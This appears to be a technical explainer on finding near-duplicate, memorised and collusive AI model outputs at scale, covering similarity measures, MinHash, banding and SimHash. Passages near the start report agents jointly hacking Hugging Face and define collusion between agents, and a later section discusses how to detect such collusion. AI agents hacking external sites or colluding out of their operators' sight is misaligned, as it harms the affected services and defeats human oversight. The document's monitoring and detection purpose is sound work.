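# Detecting near-duplicate and collusive AI model outputs by comparing them at scale

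## What is compared, and why the number of pairs is the difficulty

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write far more text than anyone can read, but a program can compare their outputs with one another or with a collection of older documents. An output, or response, is one piece of text or code that a model produces. A high similarity score may indicate that an answer recurs thousands of times, that agents have influenced one another, or that a model has reproduced a passage from its training data. An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running programs or writing to a website, often alongside many copies of itself.

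A computer can compare two texts almost instantly, but a large pool of texts contains vastly more pairs than texts. Most methods in this field are therefore designed to avoid comparing every pair.

### Who compares outputs, and with what

Developers look for duplicates in text before they train a model on it. Near-duplicates are texts that are not identical but whose similarity exceeds a stated threshold. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) cites work that puts them at between 14% and 52% of large web collections. Repetition makes the trained model worse and training more expensive, and Khan and colleagues expect more repetition as developers turn to text that other models wrote. Researchers also search model outputs for duplicates to learn how varied AI writing is. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each answered a request for a metaphor about time 50 times.

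The maintainers of the Linux operating system kernel reluctantly do this work by hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, their security list once received two or three reports a week, but by March 2026 it received five to ten a day. Most of the reports describe real bugs, but many are duplicates.

Other searches look for coordination, which is dependence between agents' actions that arises because the agents influence one another. Coordination becomes collusion when it serves an advantage that the developers or operators did not intend. The people who look for it are often outsiders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the company's agents had jointly hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning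 and collaboration*, 2026). Volunteers also search the open web for other places where agents have gathered (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026).

Other researchers want to know whether a model has reproduced its training data. They look for memorised text, which a model produces because the text was in that data and not because of the prompt or by chance. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that takes a response from one of the OLMo models, highlights the stretches that occur word for word in the training data, and shows the user the source documents. A more direct test starts from the training data. In the usual procedure, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the researcher takes a sequence of 100 tokens from the training set, gives the model the first 50, and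 checks whether it produces the remaining 50. Tokens are the units into which a program splits text, and they can be characters, words or pieces of words. "Time is a river" is four tokens if each word is a token and 15 if each character is, counting spaces.

Searches for duplicates and for coordination compare outputs with one another, while a search for memorised text compares outputs with a corpus, a fixed collection of documents. Anyone who has a pool of outputs can look for duplicates in it, and can begin looking for coordination if they also have a record of which agent wrote each output. But tracing an output through a model's whole training data requires access to that data, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

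### Similar, more similar than expected, and why

If a program gives two responses a similarity score of 0.9, we can conclude that the texts are similar. We can't tell from the score alone whether they are more similar than one would expect, or what caused the similarity. People who write about AI outputs often go straight from finding that two texts are similar to claiming a cause.

Judging whether two texts are similar requires choosing a measure and a threshold. Some measures count shared words or characters, while others compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a model, that places texts of similar meaning near one another. For example, "time is a river" and "the hours flow like water" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be close together. A threshold is the score above which a pair counts as similar. To find work that had been submitted twice,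 the organisers of a large AI conference used a threshold of 0.9 for titles and abstracts, which *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) calls "arbitrary but useful". A language model then compared the full manuscripts of the selected pairs and graded their overlap from 0 to 5, but the organisers did not let it decide whether anyone had broken the rules.

Judging whether a score is higher than expected requires a null distribution, which is the set of scores that would occur if the thing under test, such as copying, were absent. Much published work is weak here, usually because it lacks one. For two agents under suspicion, the null distribution might be the scores between agents that worked on the same tasks and had no means of contact. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. Pairs of responses to unrelated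 prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.72 that looks remarkable against unrelated prompts is therefore ordinary for different answers to the same prompt.

Similarity between human answers is another baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) gives an average similarity of 0.857 between repeated answers from one model and 0.657 between answers that different people wrote to the same prompts. Because the human answers came from different people, it is fairer to compare them with answers from different models. Those averaged 0.750, which reduces the gap from 0.20 to about 0.09.

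The cause of a match is even harder to determine. Two responses may match because one agent copied the other, because both agents run on the same model, because both reproduce the same training passage, or because the question has only one good answer. The Linux reporters sent in duplicates even though they filed on a private list where none could see what the others had sent. Torvalds, who leads the project, attributed the duplication to "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list*. A match can also be a resubmission. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) compared two rounds of proposals for experiments on a scientific instrument, and the highest score went to a proposal that its applicants had revised and sent in again.

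An investigator can also create a false appearance of coordination by filtering the pairs before testing them. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, reports that his first analysis of an agent incident appeared to show coordination between agents. He then noticed that his program had kept only pairs from different agents before testing whether such pairs were unusually common.

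### One million responses

A pool with 1,000 responses from each of 1,000 agents contains one million responses. That many agents is plausible, since Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 in a summary of the Hugging Face investigation.

Each of n texts can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of distinct pairs is

n(n − 1)/2.

For one million responses this gives 499,999,500,000 pairs, or about 500 billion. If those responses come from 1,000 agents with 1,000 responses each, there are only 499,500 pairs of agents. The suspects in a search for coordination are agents, not single responses, but comparing all of their responses takes almost as much work, because each pair of agents stands for 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, response pairs. The full comparison covers 499.5 billion pairs and leaves out only the pairs within a single agent's own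 output, which make up 0.1% of the total.

Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, uses a collection of this size. He calculates that comparing every pair at a million comparisons a second would take five days, but he rounds a day to 100,000 seconds, and the unrounded figure is nearly six days. The number of pairs grows with the square of the pool's size, so a pool ten times as large has a hundred times as many pairs.

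| Texts in the pool | Pairs | Time at one million comparisons a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | half a second |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 83 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 5.8 days |
| 10,000,000 | about 50 trillion | 19 months |

Adding computers helps only up to a point. A hundred machines would bring the pool of ten million back to about six days, but a pool ten times larger would need ten thousand machines to finish in the same time. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* (2011) notes that there may be far too many pairs to test even when each test is very easy.

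With embeddings, every pair still needs a similarity score. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* describes the method as turning a quadratic burden, one that grows with the square of the number of proposals, into a linear one. That is true of the step that takes the most computation, because the model computes one embedding per proposal. The scoring remains quadratic, which makes no noticeable difference for the proposals to a single instrument, but a million responses still require about 500 billion scores.

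Comparing only texts that have something else in common, such as a prompt, takes less computation. The metaphor experiment produced 1,250 responses to its prompt, which make 780,625 pairs, and a computer can compare those in under a second. If all 1,000 agents in the larger pool had answered the same 1,000 prompts, comparing only answers to the same prompt would leave 499.5 million pairs, a thousandth of the total. This works well for studying repetition, but it would miss an agent that carried an answer from one task to another, and it depends on knowing which prompt each response belongs to. Khan and colleagues make a similar complaint about sorting web documents by their metadata, which is often missing or wrong.

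Detecting memorised text means comparing outputs with the documents in a corpus, so the number of pairs is the number of outputs multiplied by the number of documents. Khan and colleagues tested their method on a collection of 39 million academic documents, and comparing one million responses with that collection would make 39 trillion pairs. *OLMoTrace* covers training data that runs to trillions of tokens, yet it returns matches in real time because it looks for exact matches, which can be found without comparing every pair. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a related tool that looks up a stretch of the response in a sorted index, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In each part of the index, the tool finds where the stretch would belong and examines only the two neighbouring entries.

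### Why hashing finds identical texts only

The same kind of shortcut finds exact duplicates in a pool. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and always turns the same text into the same number. "Time is a river" might become 58213, while "time was a river" becomes 90466, an unrelated number. To find all the identical responses among a million, a program computes a hash value for each one and groups the responses with the same value, without going through the pairs. Ten times as many responses therefore take roughly ten times the work, whereas comparing every pair would take roughly a hundred times.

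But one changed character is enough to hide a match. Developers can reduce this problem by standardizing the text first. CCNet, a program for preparing web text that Khan and colleagues describe, converts everything to lower case and strips special characters before it hashes each line, so differences in capitalization no longer hide a match. A changed word still hides one, and a model that answers the same question twice will usually change a few words.

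No hash function can give two texts the same value exactly when they are near-duplicates. The Made of Bugs blog post *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash* points out that near-duplication is not transitive. Response A may be just similar enough to B to pass the threshold, and B just similar enough to C, while A and C fall short because the small differences add up. But if each text has a single hash value, and A matches B and B matches C, then A must also match C. A single value per text must therefore either group A and C wrongly or separate a pair that belongs together. Practical methods such as MinHash give each text several values, chosen so that similar texts will probably agree on some of them, and compare only the pairs that do.

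A method that skips most pairs will miss some of the truly similar ones. Its performance is measured by recall, the share of truly similar pairs that it finds, and precision, the share of the pairs it reports that are truly similar. If one agent in the pool gave 1,000 slight variations of a single answer, all near-duplicates of each other, and the pool contains no other near-duplicates, there are 499,500 pairs to find. A method that reports 600,000 pairs, of which 450,000 are truly similar, has a recall of about 90% and a precision of 75%.

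Both figures should be read alongside the base rate, which is the share of all pairs that are truly similar. In this pool it is about one in a million, even though one agent did nothing but repeat itself. A person drawing pairs at random would have to read about a million, on average, to find one near-duplicate.

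## Measures of similarity between two texts

Calculating recall and precision requires a way to decide which pairs are truly similar. That decision depends heavily on the measure, because two sentences with the same meaning can score 0 on one measure and 0.95 on another. Of the six measures in common use, only cosine similarity relies on embeddings.

### Exact equality after normalisation

The strictest measure has only two results, equal and not equal. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) counts two passages as duplicates if they have the same length and the same byte at every position. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes up one.) This measure needs no threshold, and any two correct programs will give the same result.

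Many programs normalise texts before comparing them, for example by converting them to lower case, as CCNet does. Made of Bugs also suggests using one standard encoding for accented letters and reducing runs of spaces to a single space. Each of these steps discards information. *Finding Similar Items* advises against deleting spaces altogether, because "touch down" in a sentence about a plane would then match "touchdown" in a sentence about American football. Deleting punctuation turns 2.5 into 25. In Python, spaces at the start of a line affect what the program does, so even collapsing them can make two different programs look identical.

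### Jaccard similarity of shingles

Jaccard similarity, unlike exact equality, has degrees. A program splits each text into shingles, which are runs of k consecutive words or characters, and checks how many shingles the texts share. If S(A) is the set of shingles in text A, then

J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|.

The numerator is the number of shingles that appear in both texts, and the denominator is the number that appear in at least one. Broder called this ratio resemblance in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* and used it to group 30 million web pages.

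Suppose one response reads "time is a slow river that carries everyone to the sea" and another has "stream" in place of "river". Each has eleven words and therefore nine three-word shingles. The word "river" appears in three of them ("a slow river", "slow river that" and "river that carries"), and "stream" appears in the three that replace them. The other six are common to both texts. That makes twelve different shingles in all, and the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. Other shingle lengths give very different scores for the same pair:

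| Words per shingle | Shingles in each text | In both | In at least one | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 0.17 |

In general, if two texts of n words differ in one word, no shingle repeats, and at least k − 1 words stand on either side of the change, then

J = 1 − 2k/(n + 1).

With three-word shingles, one changed word gives a score of 0.94 in a text of 100 words and 0.994 in a text of 1,000. A fixed threshold therefore allows fewer changes in a short response than in a long one. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on training data for language models, used five-token shingles and aimed for a similarity of 0.8. At those settings, one changed token in the middle puts any text shorter than 49 tokens below the threshold, while a text of 500 tokens can have eleven scattered changes and still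 pass. A change at the end of a text lowers the score less than one in the middle. If "ocean" replaces "sea" at the end of the sentence about the river, only one three-word shingle changes and the score is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Very short shingles make unrelated texts look similar. With single characters, for example, almost all web pages look alike because they use the same letters. *Finding Similar Items* recommends choosing the shingle length, k, so that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document, and suggests five characters for emails and nine for research articles. Shingles made of words can use a smaller k, since a particular word is much rarer than a particular letter.

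Longer shingles also make the score more sensitive to word order, though never fully sensitive. In Broder's example, the sequences a, c, a, b, a and a, b, a, c, a have the same two-token shingles, so their similarity is 1.

All of this treats the shingles as a set, in which a shingle counts once however often it occurs. The multiset version counts repetitions. If f(t, A) is the number of times shingle t occurs in text A, the multiset similarity is

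Σ min(f(t, A), f(t, B)) / Σ max(f(t, A), f(t, B)),

where both sums run over every shingle in either text. Peng, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation*, compare AAABB with ABBBC, treating each letter as a token. The set version finds two shared letters, A and B, out of three, and gives 2/3. In the multiset version the texts share one A and two B's, which makes 3. The larger counts are three A's, three B's and one C, which makes 7, so the similarity is 3/7. *Finding Similar Items* uses another definition, in which the bottom line is simply the combined length of the texts. That would give 3/10 here, and identical texts would score only 1/2. A multiset score is hard to interpret unless its author also gives the formula.

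Counting repeated shingles can change a similarity score a lot. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares an 18-letter string with a copy in which one letter has changed, and then with an unrelated-looking seven-letter string. With two-letter shingles, the set version of Jaccard similarity is 4/7 in both cases. The multiset version is about 0.8 for the altered copy and 0.2 for the short string. Similarly, if a model gets stuck and writes one sentence fifty times, its response has almost the same set of shingles as a response that contains the sentence twice.

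Neither the set score nor the multiset score is always lower. Broder compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". With single words, the multiset score is higher than the set score, at 0.70 against 0.60, but with three-word shingles it is lower, at 0.30 against 0.43. According to skeptric's *Jaccard Shingle Inequality*, longer shingles always lower the multiset score unless it is already 0 or 1. The set score can rise with longer shingles. For example, the sequences a, b, b, a, a, x and a, b, b, a, a, y have a set score of 0.5 with single letters and 0.67 with pairs.

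Jaccard similarity also limits how far a chain of near-duplicates can drift. Broder notes that 1 − J behaves like an ordinary distance (this holds for both versions), so the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If A and B score 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must score at least 0.8. After ten such steps, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.

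### Containment, edit distance and longest common substring

A 1,000-word response that includes the whole of a 100-word passage has a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.1 with that passage, because most of the response's shingles come from elsewhere. Containment corrects for this by dividing by the shingles of one text only:

C(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|.

The containment of the passage in the response is 1, while the containment of the response in the passage is about 0.1, so anyone reporting containment has to state the direction. Containment doesn't depend on where the shared shingles appear, so a short text made up of stock phrases can score highly against a long document that uses each phrase in a different place.

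Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one text into the other. *Finding Similar Items* allows only insertions and deletions, so turning abcde into acfdeg takes three steps: delete b, insert f and insert g. Many programs also allow replacements. The two sentences about the river are then one word apart instead of two, because replacing "river" with "stream" counts as a single change. In characters they are five apart, because r, i and v become s, t and r, the final r becomes a, and m is added.

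Dividing by the length of the longer text turns the distance into a similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text).

The sentences score 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, when compared by word, and 1 − 5/54, which also happens to be 0.91, when compared by character. One changed word in a text of 100 words gives a similarity of 0.99. Edit similarity depends less on length than Jaccard similarity does, because a changed word counts once instead of changing every shingle that contains it. But moving text lowers the score a lot. If a model moves a paragraph of 80 words from the start of a long response to the end, the move counts as 80 deletions and 80 insertions.

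The calculation is also slow. The standard method fills in a table with a cell for every pair of positions, so comparing two 1,000-word responses takes a million cells. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) therefore uses a faster method to select pairs by their shingles, then counts a pair as duplicates only if its edit similarity is above 0.8.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words that two texts share. For the river and stream texts, it is the six words "that carries everyone to the sea". Changing one word in the middle of a copied page cuts the longest common substring in half, but the text around the copied page doesn't affect it. The longest common subsequence allows gaps, and for the same two texts it is ten words long.

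Searching for long shared substrings works well on long documents because a match does not depend on the surrounding text. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) first looked for near-duplicates with SimHash, which summarises the short word sequences in a document as a single number. Long documents tended to look alike under SimHash even when they were not duplicates, so the paper switched to substring search for documents of more than 6,000 characters.

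### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Cosine similarity measures whether two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings x and y it is

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of x's entries. *Finding Similar Items* works through the lists (1, 2, −1) and (2, 1, 1). The top line is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Both lists have length √6, so the bottom line is 6 and the cosine is 0.5. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

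The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different embedding models. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested models on sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 (different topics) to 1 (equivalent). Pairs rated below 0.2 got cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 from most models, and between 0.6 and 1 from models in the E5 family. A threshold of 0.9 may therefore work for one model and be useless for another.

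Cao also tested whether a negation changes the score. In one example, he compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. Eight of nine models scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both a score of 0.95. The models usually did better than this. The paraphrase was closer in about 77% of cases for pairs that people had rated above 0.8, and in about half of cases for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also cites earlier findings that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity.

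Numbers cause similar problems. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and gave each two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy reached 62% for decimals such as 0.5 and fell to chance for four-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues did not measure how close the two answers were to each other, but near-chance accuracy is what one would expect if changing a number barely moves the embedding.

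### Eight hard cases

The table shows every measure for the same eight pairs. The Jaccard column uses shingles of three words, or three tokens for the programs. No text repeats a shingle, so the set and multiset versions give the same score. Containment is the share of the first text's shingles that also appear in the second. The cosine ranges for the sentences about polar bears come from Cao's nine models. The other cosine entries are expected rather than measured, except for the one-word answer, which must score 1 because the two texts are identical.

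| Case | Equal after normalisation | Jaccard | Containment | Edit similarity | Longest common substring | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped negation: "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" / "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity" | no | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 4 words of 7 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Changed number: "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" / "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake" | no | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 4 words of 6 | probably high |
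| Shared template: "Here is a short recipe for lentil soup that the whole family will enjoy" / the same with "apple cake" | no | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 6 words of 14 | probably fairly high |
| Reordered list: "Charge the torch, pack the stove, fold the map" / "Fold the map, pack the stove, charge the torch" | no | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 3 words of 9 | probably high |
| Paraphrase: "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" / "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" | no | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 2 words of 7 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
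| Translation: "Time is a river" / "El tiempo es un río" | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | high only if the model handles both languages |
| One-word answer: "Yes" / "Yes." | yes | undefined | undefined | 1 | 1 word of 1 | 1 |
| Renamed variables: `def add(x, y): return x + y` / `def add(a, b): return a + b` | no | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 3 tokens of 12 | uncertain |

Exact equality rejects both pairs. Every other word-based measure and most of the embedding models rate the negated sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase is, so no threshold on them would keep the paraphrase and reject the negated sentence. If the difference between "safe" and "not safe" matters, a person or a language model has to read the selected pairs.

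Whether the recipes are duplicates depends on the purpose. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* counts shingle matching's ability to catch pages that differ only in the fields of a template as an advantage, because such pages add little to a training set. For someone counting the different recipes a model offers, the same match would be a false alarm. One way to avoid it is to give common material less weight. Zhang and colleagues show that "I read about Einstein in a book" has the same single-word Jaccard similarity, 4/9, with "I studied Einstein through a book" as with "I roamed about in a castle". They then weight each word by TF-IDF, which is higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the collection. The similarity with the sentence about studying Einstein rises to about 0.5, and the similarity with the castle sentence drops almost to zero. Weighting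 shingles in the same way should reduce the influence of a template that thousands of responses share.

One-word answers have no three-word shingles, so the Jaccard formula divides zero by zero and the programmer has to choose what score to assign. One-word shingles would give identical answers a score of 1, but finding thousands of matching "yes" responses would reveal little. Peng and colleagues set a minimum length in their search because very short near-duplicates are often irrelevant.

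The renamed variables are easier to deal with. Before comparing, a program can normalise the code by replacing each variable with a placeholder numbered by order of appearance, so that x and a both become v1, and y and b both become v2. The two functions are then identical.

### How the choice changes a count of duplicates

Schelpe ran two of these measures on 13,197 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Byte-exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates, while MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from short signatures, flagged 31.32% using three-word shingles and a threshold of 0.9. If the percentages are shares of all prompts, they correspond to about 767 and 4,133 prompts. This reading is uncertain because Schelpe writes that each method "captures" that percentage "of duplicates". That would normally mean recall, but he doesn't report the number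 of true duplicates needed to calculate it.

Neither figure is the true duplicate rate. Byte-exact matching misses prompts that differ by a space or a capital letter, so 5.81% is probably too low for most purposes. The MinHash figure could be too high or too low. With three-word shingles and a threshold of 0.9, changing one word in the middle of a prompt shorter than 59 words should put the pair below the threshold, which would exclude many pairs that a reader would call duplicates. But the similarity estimates are inexact, so some pairs below the threshold will pass, and long prompts that share a template can pass even if their content differs. Prompts of one or two words have no shingles, and some programs would treat them all as matches. Schelpe calls the MinHash matches "semantic" near-duplicates, but shingles capture only wording.

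Schelpe's employer sells a tool for exact matching, and the paper is a preprint. The prompts come from users, so the figures don't measure how often models repeat themselves. The gap between the figures is still plausible. Broder grouped web pages with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5. Of the 12.3 million pages that shared a group with another page, only 5.3 million were in groups containing only identical pages.

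### Which measure suits which search

For duplicates, it makes sense to start by checking whether texts are equal after normalisation, which takes little compute and gives results that are hard to dispute. Jaccard similarity can then find near-duplicates among responses of at least several dozen words, and edit similarity can check the pairs it selects. Edit similarity is better for shorter responses, where changing one word can sharply lower the Jaccard score. Only cosine similarity can find the same idea in different words, although it separates different ideas poorly.

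Detecting memorised text requires containment or the longest common substring, because the copied passage may be a small part of both the response and the source. Suppose a 1,000-word response reproduces 100 consecutive words from a 5,000-word document. Their Jaccard similarity with three-word shingles is less than 0.02, which is below any practical threshold, but their longest common substring is 100 words. Searches for near-verbatim text have to allow a few changes within the common substring.

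Collusion is the hardest case to detect because agents can influence one another without sharing any wording, and a common task makes their outputs more similar even if they were never in contact. Cosine similarity can help an investigator choose which outputs to read, but not much more. Rare material shared by two outputs is more informative, so weighted Jaccard similarity and long common substrings are more useful here. If two agents use the same invented file name, and it appears nowhere in their instructions or in the files they were given, that is better evidence of contact than a cosine similarity of 0.95 between their reports on the same bug.

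## Finding similar pairs without comparing every pair

To compute Jaccard similarity directly, a program must go through every shingle in both texts, and a pool of one million responses contains about 500 billion pairs. MinHash, which Broder introduced in 1997, replaces each text with a short list of numbers, so each comparison takes much less work. A technique called banding then uses those numbers to select a small share of the pairs to compare. Embeddings need other methods, unless the pool is small enough for a graphics processor (GPU) to compare every pair. A single GPU can do this for up to roughly ten million responses.

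### Building a MinHash signature

A text's signature is the short list of numbers that replaces it. To build one, the program splits the text into shingles, applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps only the smallest value. It repeats the hashing with other functions, keeping the smallest value each time. With k functions, the signature has k numbers, however long the text is.

The texts "time is a slow river" and "time is a slow stream" have five distinct two-word shingles between them and share three, so J is 0.6. The table shows invented values for five hash functions.

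| Shingle | Appears in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 | Hash 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| time is | both | 61 | 12 | 85 | 40 | 77 |
| is a | both | 24 | 70 | 33 | 58 | 19 |
| a slow | both | 90 | 45 | 52 | 27 | 64 |
| slow river | first text | 37 | 83 | 8 | 66 | 50 |
| slow stream | second text | 72 | 29 | 41 | 15 | 93 |
| **Smallest, first text** | | 24 | 12 | 8 | 27 | 19 |
| **Smallest, second text** | | 24 | 12 | 33 | 15 | 19 |

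The last two rows are the signatures. They agree in three of five positions, so the estimate is 0.6. With only five hash functions, the estimate is exactly right by luck.

To see why agreement estimates J, consider one hash function and all the shingles that appear in at least one of the texts. If the function assigns values at random, each of these shingles is equally likely to have the smallest value. When the shingle with the smallest value appears in both texts, it is the minimum for both, so the signatures agree. When it appears in only one text, as "slow river" does under hash 3, the other text's minimum must be larger and the signatures disagree. The signatures therefore agree exactly when the smallest value belongs to a shared shingle, so

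P(agree) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)| = J(A, B).

The proof assumes a perfectly random ordering with no ties, which real hash functions only approximate. Made of Bugs warns that the hash functions also must not be correlated with one another in the wrong way, but says efficient solutions exist.

Each position in the signature works like a coin toss that comes up "agree" with probability J. If the k tosses are independent, the share of agreements has an average of J and a standard error of

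SE = √(J(1 − J)/k).

For J = 0.8 and 112 hash functions, the standard error is √(0.16/112), or 0.038, so about 95% of estimates fall between 0.73 and 0.87. Halving the error takes four times as many functions. Khan and colleagues tried between 32 and 256 functions, found that accuracy generally improved with more functions, and settled on 256.

*Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, a 1997 paper by Broder and three colleagues, describes a variant that uses one random ordering and keeps several values from it. The resulting summaries can estimate containment as well as Jaccard similarity.

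### Banding

Signatures reduce the computation needed for each comparison, but not the number of pairs. Banding reduces that number by dividing each signature into b bands of r values. Within each band, the program groups responses whose r values all match. Two responses that share a group in at least one band become a candidate pair. Exact duplicates are also found by grouping responses by hash value, and banding repeats that grouping once per band.

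The probability that a pair becomes a candidate follows from J:

- One position agrees with probability J.
- All r positions in a band agree with probability J^r.
- A band fails to match with probability 1 − J^r.
- All b bands fail with probability (1 − J^r)^b.

The pair becomes a candidate unless every band fails, so

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used 14 bands of 8 values to remove duplicates from Arabic, Turkish and Hindi training text. A pair with J = 0.8 matches in a given band with probability 0.8^8, or 0.168. It matches in none of the 14 bands with probability (1 − 0.168)^14, or about 0.08, so it becomes a candidate with probability 0.92. The probability of becoming a candidate is 0.56 at J = 0.7 and 0.05 at J = 0.5.

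Other settings give very different results. According to Made of Bugs, OpenAI probably used a single band of ten values when preparing GPT-3's training data. The post also includes a worked example with four bands of five values each.

| Jaccard similarity | 1 band of 10 | 4 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 | 16 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.5 | under 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
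| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.97 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Longer bands make the method stricter, and more bands make it more lenient. Many long bands produce a steeper rise but require a longer signature. The single band of ten would miss about two thirds of pairs with a similarity of 0.9, so it suits only almost identical texts.

These probabilities apply to one pair at a time. If an agent wrote 1,000 slight variations of an answer, a variation that misses one match will probably still match many others. According to Made of Bugs, even with a single band, a set of very similar documents should end up in two or three groups at most, so the search still finds almost all of the duplication.

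How much work banding saves depends on how similar ordinary pairs are. With 14 bands of 8, if every pair among a million responses had a similarity of 0.1, banding would select about 70,000 of the 500 billion pairs. At 0.2 it would select 18 million, and at 0.3 about 460 million. A long shared template or the same quoted prompt can easily raise similarity by that much, so it makes sense to remove shared text before building the signatures.

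### SimHash

SimHash, which Charikar published in 2002, estimates cosine similarity, much as MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity. It turns an embedding into a string of bits, and embeddings that point in similar directions get similar strings.

To compute one bit, the program picks a random hyperplane through the origin, the many-dimensional equivalent of a line that cuts a sheet of paper in two. The bit is 1 if the embedding lies on one side and 0 if it lies on the other. To find the side, the program draws a random number from a normal distribution for each entry of the embedding, multiplies the two, and checks whether the sum of the products is positive. It uses the same hyperplanes for every response.

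Two embeddings get different bits when the hyperplane passes between them. To find how often this happens, consider only the flat plane that contains both embeddings. The hyperplane crosses it in a straight line through the origin, and every direction of that line is equally likely. The possible directions cover an angle of π, or 180°, and those that separate the embeddings cover the angle θ between them. Therefore

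P(bits differ) = θ/π.

If the 64-bit SimHashes of two responses differ in 8 positions, the estimated angle between their vectors is 8/64 of 180°, or 22.5°, and its cosine is 0.92. The standard error of the share of differing bits is √(0.125 × 0.875/64), or 0.041, which corresponds to 7.4°. One standard error either way gives cosines from 0.87 to 0.97, so 64 bits are enough for a rough sort but not for a precise threshold.

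SimHash also works on shingles. The program gives each shingle a 64-bit hash. At each bit position, it adds one for every shingle whose bit is 1 and subtracts one for every shingle whose bit is 0. The final bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The longer river and stream sentences from the previous section share six of their nine three-word shingles, so their cosine similarity is 6/9 and their SimHashes are expected to differ in 17 bits. The SimHashes of two 1,000-word responses that differ in one word are expected to differ in fewer than two bits.

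A million SimHashes still make 500 billion pairs, but a program can find those that differ in very few bits without comparing every pair. If it cuts each 64-bit string into four blocks of 16 bits, two strings that differ in at most three positions must match in at least one block. The program can therefore group the responses by block, as it does with bands. A difference of three bits corresponds to a cosine of about 0.99. Pairs with a cosine of 0.9 differ in nine bits on average, and only about 1% of them would pass a three-bit limit.

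Finding the others takes more bits. With 50 bands of 16 bits each, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 becomes a candidate about 99% of the time. But more than a third of pairs with a cosine of 0.7 also become candidates, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 0.7 is an ordinary score for different answers to the same prompt. If most outputs in the pool answer the same prompt, SimHash at these settings saves little work.

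### Nearest-neighbour indexes

Most embedding searches use an index that adapts to where the embeddings lie, instead of random hyperplanes. Faiss, a software library from Meta researchers, includes two common types of such index, inverted lists and graphs.

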